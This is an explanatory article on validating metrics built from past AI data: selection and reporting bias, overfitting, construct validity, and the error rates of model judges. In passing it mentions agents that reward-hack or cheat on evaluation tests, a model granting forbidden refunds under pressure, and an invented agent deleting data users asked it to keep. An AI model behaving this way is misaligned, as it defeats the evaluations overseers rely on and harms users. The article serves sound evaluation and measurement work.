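# Validating metrics derived from past data before institutions use them in AI evaluation

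## What it means to derive a metric from past data and to validate it

Companies, governments and researchers judge AI systems largely by numbers, such as how many tasks a system completes, how often it misbehaves and how many hours of work it saves. Some of these numbers come from tests built for the purpose, but many come from existing material, including chat transcripts, AI agent logs, staff time records and the published scores of earlier models. A *retrospective metric* is a measure that people define or fit on data collected before anyone decided to use the measure. *Validating* it means testing, on data that played no part in building it, whether it is accurate enough for a stated use. The use matters because a metric that helps engineers decide which transcripts to read first may be useless for deciding whether to release a model.

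### An invented example: the retry rate

In this example, which is invented along with its figures, a team at an AI company has 1,000 old transcripts of its coding agent, a language model that completes programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. The team notices that runs usually fail when the agent retries failed steps many times. It sets a threshold of five retries. Of the 300 runs above the threshold, 240 failed (80%), compared with 140 of the other 700 (20%). The team proposes a release criterion based on the "retry rate", the share of runs with more than five retries. Under this criterion, a new model may be released if its retry rate is under 20%.

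The company wants to know how often the new model will fail its users. That is the *target outcome*, the real-world result that the decision depends on and that the metric stands in for. Error can enter at five stages between the transcripts and the decision: which records exist, how somebody labelled them, which version of the metric the team chose, which results it reported, and what decision the number informs.

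If impatient users stopped the worst runs by hand and the logging system kept only runs that finished, the 1,000 transcripts understate how often runs fail, perhaps most of all among runs with many retries.

Someone, or some program, also has to mark each run as a success or a failure. The team might rely on automatic tests or on a *model judge*, a language model that labels or scores transcripts. Wrong marks can be common even in well-known public material. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent staffs an airline's customer-service desk, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. In some, the official answer contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow. When they dropped those tasks, the average share of tasks that 13 models solved five times out of five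 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. (The surviving tasks may also be the easier ones, so 40% is not an estimate of how the models would do on a repaired set of 50.)

The team set the threshold at five retries, but it could have chosen three or ten, or counted only identical commands. If it tried all of these versions and kept the one that separated the runs best, the 80% and the 20% overstate how well the metric works.

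Reporting can distort the picture further, since a pattern that holds for one agent may not hold for another. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) found that failed runs of the agent RepairAgent averaged 40 steps and successful ones 22, while the two averages were similar for another agent, AutoCodeRover. A company memo that covered only an agent like RepairAgent would give readers a rule that does not apply to AutoCodeRover.

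The last step is deciding what to use the metric for. The retry rate does little harm when it is wrong if people only use it to sort transcripts for human readers. Making it a release criterion gives engineers a reason to reduce retries, which they can do by making the agent give up sooner.

Careful work at every one of these stages would still leave the team with a problem. Suppose it now sorts the same 1,000 invented runs by the difficulty of the task:

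| | More than five retries | Five or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 239 of 280 failed (85%) | 90 of 100 failed (90%) |
| Easy tasks | 1 of 20 failed (5%) | 50 of 600 failed (8%) |
| All tasks | 240 of 300 failed (80%) | 140 of 700 failed (20%) |

Among both hard and easy tasks, runs with many retries failed slightly less often than the others. The pattern in the bottom row arises because hard tasks produce both retries and failures. A model that retried more on every task, and solved more tasks as a result, would fail the release criterion.

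Something similar has happened with real agents, with run length in place of retries. According to *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) repeated the comparison on 9,374 runs by 19 agents, all working on the same 500 programming tasks. Every agent took more steps when it failed, by 14% to 112%. They then compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, and found that successful runs averaged more steps than failed ones (44.0 versus 39.6). The agents that solve more tasks may simply take more steps on everything, so this result does not prove that extra steps help. But it is enough to rule out run length by itself as a warning of failure, and Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against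 using it that way.

### Fit, test and baseline

The 80% and 20% describe *in-sample fit*, which is how well a metric matches the data used to build it. An *out-of-sample test* compares the metric's predictions with cases that were not used to define, fit or choose it. The team should test a *frozen metric*, whose definition, prompts, code and thresholds are fixed before anyone sees the test data. Otherwise the team can adjust the five-retry threshold after a bad result, and the test data become part of the data used to fit the metric.

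Suppose the team does freeze its metric, and the next model has a retry rate of 10%. If the old failure rates carry over, the model should fail in 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 20% = 26% of runs. It actually fails in 36%, so the prediction is off by ten points. The simplest prediction the team could have made without the metric, the *naive baseline*, is that the new model will fail as often as the old one did. The old model failed in 38% of runs, so this prediction is off by only two points.

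### Why the fit to old data is too good

In the simplest case, a team predicts next month's failure rate for an unchanging system by averaging the n past monthly rates. Each monthly rate is a fixed true value plus independent random noise with variance σ². Because the average is computed from the past rates, including their noise, it lies closer to them than the true value does, and its expected squared error on them is σ² − σ²/n. In a new month, the expected squared error is σ² + σ²/n, where σ² comes from that month's noise and σ²/n from the average's error in estimating the true value. This is 2σ²/n higher than on the past months.

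Statisticians call this gap *optimism*. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give its general form:

expected error on new data − expected error on old data = (2/n) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Here yᵢ is an observed value, ŷᵢ is the fitted formula's value for the same case, and the covariance measures how closely the fitted value follows the observed one, including its noise. For ordinary least-squares regression with p coefficients, the gap is 2σ²p/n, which grows with p because each added coefficient lets the formula follow the noise a little more closely.

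Suppose the team predicts failure rates from five quantities in the logs, fitting one coefficient for each on 20 past model versions. The noise has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so σ² is 16. The gap between the expected squared error on new data and on the old versions is 2 × 16 × 5/20 = 8. If the linear form is right, that error is 12 on the old versions and 20 on new data, or typical errors of about 3.5 and 4.5 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the five quantities take the same values in the new cases as in the old. If they are instead drawn anew from a normal distribution, Rosset and Tibshirani's formula gives a gap of 9.7.

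With n = 1,000 the gap would shrink to 0.16, but that isn't enough to validate the retry rate, because the release decision concerns models, not runs. If the 1,000 transcripts came from four models, the team has only four observations of how retry rates and failure rates vary together across models. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) explains that searching among many candidate formulas also adds optimism that p, the number of coefficients in the chosen formula, doesn't count. The formula for the gap also assumes that the relation between the logs and the failures stays the same, and a new model may well change it.

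Optimism is also an average, so in a single test the error can be smaller on held-out data than on the data used for fitting. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, worked with the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks. For each task, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, fitted a prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on the task, and predicted the top 20%. The mean squared error rose from 0.860 on the fitted scores to 1.156 on the held-out ones. For a baseline that used only the size of each model, it rose from 1.699 to 3.561. Yet Kearns's method had a smaller error on the held-out scores in 13 of the 19 tasks, and a few tasks with large misses pulled the average up. The held-out scores all came from the top of the range, so the rise reflects the difficulty of extrapolating as well as optimism.

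### Reliability, predictive validity and construct validity

Calling a metric "good" can mean several things. *Reliability* means that the metric gives the same result when repeated. *Predictive validity* means that it forecasts the target outcome. *Construct validity* means that it measures the construct it is named after, where a construct is a property, such as caution or mathematical ability, that nobody can observe directly. Reliability limits predictive validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that a metric's correlation with an outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 allows a correlation of at most 0.8. But a highly reliable metric may still predict the outcome poorly.

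One questionnaire for language models produced reliable scores that had little relation to the models' behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked each model 300 questions about its own habits, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and repeated every question 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, and the models' trait scores barely changed between runs (correlations of at least .965). Then 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and its rated behaviour was .09. For guardedness, the trait on which the human ratings were most reliable, it was −.14. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain these results, since Contreras calculates that the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78. The correlation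 for wordiness was higher, at .40, but its interval includes zero. The guardedness score would therefore not help someone choose a cautious model, even though it is stable.

Even the stability of the models' ranking depended on what counted as repeating the test. When Contreras asked about the same habits through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the new ranking was unrelated to the original one.

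A metric can also predict outcomes without construct validity. The retry rate might forecast failures for years if the company's mix of tasks stayed the same, but mostly because it tracked how hard the tasks were. Anyone who renamed it "agent confusion" would be wrong about what it measured.

The usual evidence for a construct that can't be observed directly is a pattern of correlations. A mathematics test should agree with other mathematics tests more than with a test of history trivia. Kearns shows how this can go wrong. When the standard statistical model from psychology was applied to the 19 tasks, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Nearly half of that factor's variation was associated with the number of parameters in the AI model, so the factor can't simply be called general ability. For some constructs, only indirect evidence is available. *Assessing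 the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out any comparison with an established standard, because none exists for properties such as an AI system's awareness of its own situation. Many benchmarks lack even indirect evidence. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which slightly less than half of the benchmarks had no reported construct validation, either as argument or as data.

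### What institutional use adds

The people who build a metric usually know where it is weak. The retry-rate team remembers the killed runs and the arbitrary cutoff at five. Institutional use begins when others rely on the number without that knowledge, often after its makers have moved on. Two years later, the company's agent may hand its work to sub-agents whose retries are not recorded in the main log. The measured retry rate would then drop to almost zero and every model would pass, but no one would have compared the rate with actual failures since the first memo.

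How much damage this does depends on the decision. If a company releases a model because of a misleadingly high score, its users are exposed to the model's faults before the company learns of the mistake. Kirgis and colleagues note that benchmark scores already shape decisions about release, funding and deployment, and they give an example of what a score can miss. On their corrected airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but simulated customers who pushed for a forbidden refund or upgrade got one about four times as often from GPT-4 Turbo.

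When a score above a safety threshold triggers stricter safeguards, the metric's average error matters less than its error near the threshold, where the past data may include few cases or none. A public index combines many scores into one figure, which readers may use to compare models that did not exist when the index's makers chose the weights.

Regulation can keep a metric in use for even longer. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which Kearns quotes, classes a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and lets evaluators establish this with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, cautions against treating benchmark results alone as assurance for such policy decisions. A benchmark adopted under Article 51 would help determine a developer's legal duties, even for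 models built long after anyone last checked the benchmark against outcomes.

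## How missing records and selective reporting bias a metric

A retrospective metric can use only cases that somebody recorded and kept. *Selection bias* arises when the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases of interest. *Reporting bias* arises when the chance of publishing a result depends on what the result is. The same formula gives the size of both errors.

### The size of the bias

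In a hypothetical example, an AI agent receives 1,000 tasks, half easy and half hard. It succeeds at 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, so its true success rate is 60%. The log captures 90% of the easy tasks but only 10% of the hard ones, perhaps because hard tasks run long and the logging system drops long sessions.

| | All tasks | Successes among all tasks | Tasks in the log | Successes in the log |
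|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Hard | 500 | 150 | 50 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 500 | 420 (84%) |

The agent's success rate in the log is 84%, which is 24 points above its true rate, even though every entry is correct.

To see where the 24 points come from, let Y be 1 for a task that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. Let R be 1 for a task in the log and 0 for any other, and let p be the share of tasks in the log. The success rate in the log is the average of Y × R divided by p, here 0.42/0.5 = 0.84. The covariance of Y and R, which measures how far success and recording go together, is the average of Y × R minus the true success rate times p. Dividing this covariance by p gives

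mean among recorded cases − true mean = Cov(Y, R) / p

In the example, the covariance is 0.42 − 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.12. Dividing it by 0.5 gives 0.24. The formula also holds when Y is a quantity such as hours saved or a benchmark score.

The formula doesn't include the number of records, so logging ten million tasks in the same way would still give 84%. When a log captures only a small share of tasks, a small difference between the recording rates for successes and failures is enough to make the metric misleading. For example, if an agent succeeds half the time and its log captures 1.5% of the successes and 0.5% of the failures, the recorded success rate is 75%.

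Selection can also create a false trend. If next year's log captures 30% of the hard tasks instead of 10%, the recorded success rate will drop from 84% to 75% with no change in the agent. A comparison of two models has the same weakness if one is slower or attracts different users and so loses a different share of its sessions.

### Which tasks reach the log

People choose which tasks to give an AI system before anything is logged. They tend to bring it tasks they expect it to do well, and they take on tasks they wouldn't have bothered with before. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found signs of this when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Respondents reported a median speedup of 3 times from using AI, but when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI made their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

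METR had expected survey answers about speed to be higher than answers about value. In its example, a researcher spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week, the apparent speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, even if the website is worth very little. The gap between speed and value was smaller than METR expected, and METR thinks the choice of tasks plausibly affected its 2025 randomised trials too. The survey figures are self-reported and have missing records of their own, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

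A log of AI use covers only the tasks people chose to give the AI. A company that applied the logged success rate to the work its staff still do by hand would probably overestimate how well the AI would do that work. It could instead underestimate the AI if staff turned to it mainly when they were stuck.

The log may also omit tasks that people did bring to the agent, because some users opt out of data collection and some business contracts stop the provider from reading customers' sessions. The direction of the bias depends on whose sessions are missing. If businesses use the agent on large private codebases and hobbyists use it on small projects, a log of only the hobbyists' sessions probably overstates how often the agent succeeds.

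Abandoned sessions mostly hide failures. In the retry-rate example, the log shows 380 failures in 1,000 runs (38%). If users had stopped another 100 runs by hand that were never logged, and 90 of those would have failed, the true failure rate would be 470 out of 1,100 (43%).

### Missing cells in tables of benchmark scores

If published benchmark scores are arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, most of the cells are empty. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected scores from developers and independent testers, and searched for the scores of any new model a source mentioned. By May 2026 the dataset covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but had scores for only 4,493 of the 59,408 cells (7.6%). Most cells can remain empty even after models with few scores are dropped. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) kept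 only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, and still had scores for just 19% of the cells (1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks).

Popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented in the available scores, which can distort even a simple average. If model A scores 90 on an easy benchmark and nobody has run it on a hard one, its average is 90. If model B scores 92 on the easy benchmark and 40 on the hard one, its average is 66. Model A ranks higher even though it scored lower on the only benchmark with results for both models.

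*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which compares Indian language models with leading ones from elsewhere, has gaps of this kind. The Indian models do best on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported score on either. Several leading models had already passed 90 on MMLU, so readers would learn little from another high score, and treating the blanks as poor results would be a mistake. But a developer may also leave out a score because the test is expensive or because the result doesn't suit its marketing, and readers can't tell from a blank cell which reason applies.

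One response is to estimate the missing cells from the others. Ho and colleagues fit the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. The formula solves the problem of models A and B, because it estimates difficulty separately and so doesn't penalise a model for having taken a hard test. It assumes that a single number captures a model's ability. To give unbiased estimates it also needs the choice of which cells to fill to be unrelated to how far a model's score lies above or below the formula's prediction.

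Developers could easily break that second condition. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If a developer published scores only on the kind of benchmark that suited its models, the formula would overestimate their general ability.

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the choice of benchmarks by dropping random subsets 100 times. The median estimated rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, close to their main figure of 0.55, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. But random deletion only imitates scores that are missing by chance, so this stability is weak evidence about the effect of scores that are missing for a reason.

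The usual test of such estimates has a similar weakness, because it covers only scores that were recorded. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) introduces MatrixFormer, a system for filling gaps in tables, and tests it by hiding recorded scores and predicting them. On one sparse table of models and benchmarks, MatrixFormer was given a model's scores on up to 15 selected benchmarks and had to predict the rest. Its root-mean-square error was 0.907, compared with 1.179 for a standard regression method that did about as well as guessing each benchmark's average. This improvement was measured only on cells that evaluators had chosen to fill, and the error on the empty cells is unknown until someone runs those tests. An organisation that relies on estimated scores could pick some of the empty cells at random, run those tests, and compare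 the results with the estimates.

### What developers publish and what they leave out

Ten teams compare a new model with its predecessor, which is equally good. Because of noise, the teams measure differences of −6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6 points, which average zero. If only the teams with a positive difference publish, readers see 1, 3, 4 and 6, all accurately reported, for an average gain of 3.5 points. (The covariance formula gives the same answer. The average of Y × R is 1.4 and p is 0.4, so the bias is 1.4/0.4 = 3.5.) Adding a hundred teams that also publish only positive differences would not remove this apparent gain, but more precise tests would shrink it. Halving the noise would halve the gain to 1.75 points.

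In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that AI developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Annotators scored the reporting on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

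Some of that gap comes from how the study selected the two groups. It included developers' reports because the developers had released models, and gave a report zero for any topic it didn't cover. It found third-party papers by searching for evaluations on each topic, so outsiders who had never studied a topic were unlikely to be included.

The fall over time in scores for developers' own reporting is harder to explain away. The average score on environmental cost fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. The mix of developers changed between those dates, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta, for example, reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

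Safety results for AI agents are scarcer still. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with developers. It found no published internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. It found capability benchmark scores for nine. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries but commented substantively on only four of the 30, so some may have run safety tests that the index doesn't show.

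These counts show that many results are missing, but not that bad results go missing more often than good ones, which is what reporting bias requires. The most direct evidence for that comes from ten interviews that Reuel and colleagues held with model developers. One interviewee said of environmental impact that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that their organisation played down bias because of the political climate. Others gave reasons unrelated to results, such as a lack of staff or good methods. Ten anonymous interviews can't establish how common each reason is.

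Developers can also publish only the flattering version of a result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns about companies that report results only for models with safeguards switched on. Those results understate how dangerous a model would be if someone got around the safeguards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies privately tested several variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, and submitted only the score of the one they preferred.

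There is some evidence against a bias from selective reporting. Ho and colleagues reasoned that if developers trained for particular benchmarks or reported selectively, models would look more capable on benchmarks that developers publicise than on those they ignore. They compared nine benchmarks that appeared in at least one leading developer's publications with ten that did not, all from 2024 or later. Models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large (p-values ran from 0.1 to 0.37), so the difference could be chance. With only 19 benchmarks, however, the test could easily miss a modest effect. It would also leave out any bad score that a developer withheld and nobody else measured.

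Independent results would make selective reporting easier to catch, but few exist. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, merged public results from leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions into one database of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The database covers 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, roughly 1.4% of the possible combinations. For 98.2% of those pairs, only one party had reported a result.

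Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups of results. The threshold ignores sampling noise and testers often use different settings, so these gaps don't necessarily mean that anyone picked a flattering number. Readers can rarely tell which explanation is right, because for 96.5% of entries the source omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's output. Among 180 pairs with reports from both the developer and an outsider, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and developers supplied none.

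The cards show such gaps beside each score, along with who reported the score and whether other reports disagree. They can't show results that nobody released. In the study, developers were the only source for 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks but just 0.8% of those on safety benchmarks. The lower figure is reassuring if it means that outsiders check safety claims well, but it could also mean that developers publish few safety results, which would fit what Staufer and colleagues found for agents.

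### Why incident counts are poor estimates of risk

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database hold events that somebody noticed, recognised as an AI failure and chose to report. Suppose two systems each cause 100 harmful events in a year. The first operator reviews its logs carefully and notices 40 of the events, while the second notices 10. If each operator reports half of what it notices, the database will list 20 events for the first system and 5 for the second, so the more closely monitored system will look four times as dangerous.

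In the Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of 30 agents. These included Claude Code, the only agent with public information on all eight of the index's safety fields, and Manus, which had information on only one. Moonshot AI's agent also had information on one field, but they found no incidents or concerns for it. Nobody can tell from this whether Moonshot AI's agent was safer or whether fewer people had looked for problems in it.

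Incident counts also lack a denominator. Twenty events in ten thousand sessions and twenty in ten million produce the same number of entries, and a yearly rise may reflect more users or more press attention. One confirmed entry proves that a kind of failure can happen, so incident databases are useful for deciding what to test. Estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how often people used the system and what share of its failures reached the database.

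### Sampling, reweighting and bounds

An organisation that controls its own logs can best remedy this bias by drawing a random sample from all sessions before anyone knows their outcomes. Random selection makes the expected covariance between outcome and recording zero, no matter how small a share of the traffic is sampled. If the true success rate is 60%, a random sample of 1,000 sessions will usually give an estimate within three points of that rate. The biased log in the first example would be 24 points off even with a million sessions.

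Sampling sessions avoids selection bias only if the organisation has a complete list of sessions and can establish the outcome of each one sampled. The sample is still biased if the list omits sessions from users who opted out, or if nobody can work out what happened in abandoned sessions. Even a perfect sample covers only the tasks that people brought.

If it is too late to sample, a team can *reweight* the records, weighting each one by 1 divided by its chance of being logged. In the first example, easy tasks had a 90% chance of being logged and hard tasks had a 10% chance. The 405 recorded successes on easy tasks stand for 405/0.9 = 450, and the 15 on hard tasks stand for 15/0.1 = 150. The total is 600 successes in 1,000 tasks, which is the correct 60%.

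The team has to know each task type's chance of being recorded, which usually requires an outside count of all the tasks by type. It also has to assume that, within each type, success doesn't affect recording. Suppose instead that the log still captures 50 of the 500 hard tasks, but that it includes 36 of the 150 successes and 14 of the 350 failures. Reweighting now gives (450 + 360)/1,000 = 81%. The team couldn't detect the problem from the log, because it contains the same number of hard tasks as before. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, since those 50 records now determine half of it.

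Reweighting cannot correct for a type of case that never enters the record, because there is no record to attach a weight to. If the log captured no hard tasks, the team would see a 90% success rate with or without weights, and the true rate could be anything from 45% to 95%. The same problem arises when someone judges an agent's behaviour in unreadable business accounts from its behaviour in consumer chats, or studies released models to learn about the variants that developers dropped. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of how design choices affect language models' scores, acknowledges that variants nobody trained or reported are unobservable and does not correct for them. The only options are to collect some of the missing cases or to assume that they resemble the recorded ones.

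A team that doesn't want to make that assumption can calculate *worst-case bounds*. It supposes first that every unrecorded case failed and then that every one succeeded. If a share p of cases is in the record and their success rate is m, the true rate lies between

p × m and p × m + (1 − p)

In the first example, p is 0.5 and m is 0.84, so the bounds are 42% and 92%. A release rule requiring 40% success would be met however the missing tasks turned out, but the data couldn't show whether a rule requiring 70% was met. If the team can defend the claim that unrecorded tasks succeed no more often than recorded ones, the upper bound falls to 84%.

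The distance between the bounds equals the share of missing cases. For the benchmark table with 7.6% of its cells filled, the average of all the scores could lie anywhere in a range of 92 points, which is too wide to be useful. Bounds can also be too wide when misbehaviour is rare, even if few records are missing. If a company has records of 99% of its sessions and finds misbehaviour in 0.1% of those, the true rate could be as low as 0.099% or as high as 1.099%, because the missing 1% could hold ten times as many cases as the rest. For an outcome with no natural maximum, such as hours saved, there is no upper bound.

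### Registers and common test runs

These methods need some idea of how many cases are missing, and readers of published results seldom have one. Statisticians sometimes look instead for signs of selection in the published results. If people publish noisy results mainly when the effect looks large, published effects will tend to be larger where the standard error is larger. A method called PET-PEESE fits a line or curve to that relationship and uses the effect it predicts at a standard error of zero as the corrected estimate. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* applied this correction, and its main conclusions held. But the method only detects selection that depends on the standard error, so it would not reveal that a developer had withheld one precise, unfavourable result.

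A register of planned evaluations would show when results are missing. Before running a test, the developer would record the model version, benchmark and settings. In the example of the ten teams, a reader who found ten registered plans and four favourable results would know that six results were missing, though not what they were. This depends on developers registering every run, including private trials of models they may never release, and on somebody checking the list. Little of this happens yet. In the database that Reuel and colleagues built for *Evaluation Cards*, the field for a link to a registered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks, though automatic data collection may have missed a few links.

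Third-party test runs go further because they supply the missing scores. In these runs, one organisation chooses the models and benchmarks, tests every combination with the same settings and publishes all the results. Epoch AI, the research institute where several of the *Rosetta Stone* researchers work, comes close to this with the benchmarks it runs itself. It tests many of the same models on a large share of those benchmarks, with consistent settings.

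Such a programme still has to choose its models without regard to how they are likely to score. Outside testers have tended to choose popular models. Reuel and colleagues found that third-party studies of social impact concentrated on American models, followed by Chinese ones. Testing every model under the same settings can also favour the models those settings suit best. Testers also depend on developers for access. To measure what a model could do once someone had defeated its safeguards, they may need a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. Testing a model can't reveal some information, such as the working conditions of the people who label training data, so the developer has to disclose it.

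## How errors by a model judge enter a transcript metric

A random sample of sessions removes selection bias, but someone still has to work out what happened in each session. People can read a few hundred transcripts, but for a hundred thousand, organisations usually use a model judge. The resulting figure is a count of the judge's labels, and its error depends on how often the judge is wrong and how common the behaviour is.

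### From transcripts to a percentage

In an invented example, a company wants to know how often its coding agent deletes data that the user told it to keep. It draws 100,000 transcripts at random from a month's sessions. Many are too long to give to a judge cheaply, so a program compresses them, either by cutting long command outputs or by having a language model summarise each stage of the work. The company writes a prompt that defines a forbidden deletion and sends it to the judge with each compressed transcript. The judge answers yes or no, with a short reason. People then label some of the transcripts without seeing the judge's answers, and the company compares the two sets of labels. Finally, it divides the number of yes answers by 100,000. (Some judges return a quantity instead, such as METR's, which estimates how long a task would have taken without AI.)

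Summarising a transcript can remove evidence before the judge sees it. If summaries keep the sign of a deletion 80% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the deletions that remain in the summaries, together they find 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of deletions. People who checked the judge against the same summaries would report 90%, so they need to read the full transcripts to count the deletions that the summaries left out.

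How much a team can safely cut from a transcript depends on what it is looking for. Kirgis and colleagues note that the record of an agent's steps may be enough to study what the agent can do. Identifying *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the intended task, also requires the full instructions and constraints. Identifying a forbidden deletion likewise requires the user's request to keep the data, which may have come hundreds of steps earlier. Since judges can give different answers to the same case, Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging each judge's input, scoring instructions and decision.

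Government bodies have begun to write guidance on this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has used AI tools to find agents that cheated on its own tests. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and other evaluators on building *scanners*, tools that search transcripts for a given kind of event. The process starts with preparing the logs, then alternates between designing the scanner and validating it. The paper includes case studies that use Inspect Scout, free software that UK AISI built with the company Meridian Labs.

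This loop is the sensible way to write a prompt, since nobody foresees every odd case, but the team still needs held-out transcripts to measure the final version's error rates.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the observed rate

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, so 1 − specificity is its false-positive rate. The judge's flags come from both groups:

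observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that forbidden deletions occur in 0.1% of sessions, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In the company's 100,000 transcripts, the expected counts are:

| | Forbidden deletion | No forbidden deletion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Judge does not | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
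| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The observed rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flags are real. For a common behaviour, the same judge would give a rate quite close to the true one. If the true rate were 40%, the observed rate would be 36.6%. When a behaviour is rare, almost every transcript could be falsely flagged, so even a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false flags than real ones.

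False positives also make real changes harder to see. If the next model made forbidden deletions in 0.2% of sessions instead of 0.1%, the observed rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%, which a manager looking at a chart would probably mistake for noise.

Someone who knew the judge's error rates could recover the truth by rearranging the formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

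Here that gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089/0.89 = 0.1%. The calculation takes the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the specificity produces a large error in the answer.

### Why a few dozen human labels are not enough

Suppose the company checks the specificity by having people read 50 transcripts that contain no forbidden deletion. If the true specificity is 99%, there is a 61% chance that the judge makes no mistakes on them. The company would then estimate the specificity at 100% and calculate a true rate of 1.2%, which is twelve times the actual rate. If the judge wrongly flags one of the 50, the estimated specificity is 98% and the formula gives a true rate of about −1%. More mistakes would lower the result further, so no outcome of a 50-transcript check gives the right rate.

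A perfect score on the 50 would not be strong evidence for the judge either, because a judge with a false-positive rate of 5.8% would still have a 5% chance of achieving it. People would have to label about 50,000 clean transcripts to bring the standard error of the corrected rate down to 0.05 percentage points, which is still half the true rate. They would also have to make very few mistakes, because wrongly marking one transcript in a thousand would add as many false cases as there are real ones.

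A judge's sensitivity is difficult to measure because forbidden deletions are rare. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts contains about one, which is too few to estimate the percentage that the judge catches. A team can write artificial cases or collect known incidents, but both may be easier to spot than the deletions that nobody has noticed.

### Correcting the rate with a random labelled sample

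There is a way to correct the estimate without calculating sensitivity and specificity at all. People label a random sample of the transcripts that the judge has labelled, and the company uses the average difference to adjust the judge's overall rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all transcripts + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

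Suppose the company also wants to know how often users had to correct the agent, and the judge labels 30% of all transcripts as containing a correction. In a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, human reviewers label 24% that way and the judge labels 31%. The adjusted rate is 30 + (24 − 31) = 23%. If the judge and the reviewers disagreed on 110 of the 1,000, the standard error is about 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.35 for the human labels alone. Using the judge with 1,000 human labels is therefore about as precise as using 1,700 human labels alone.

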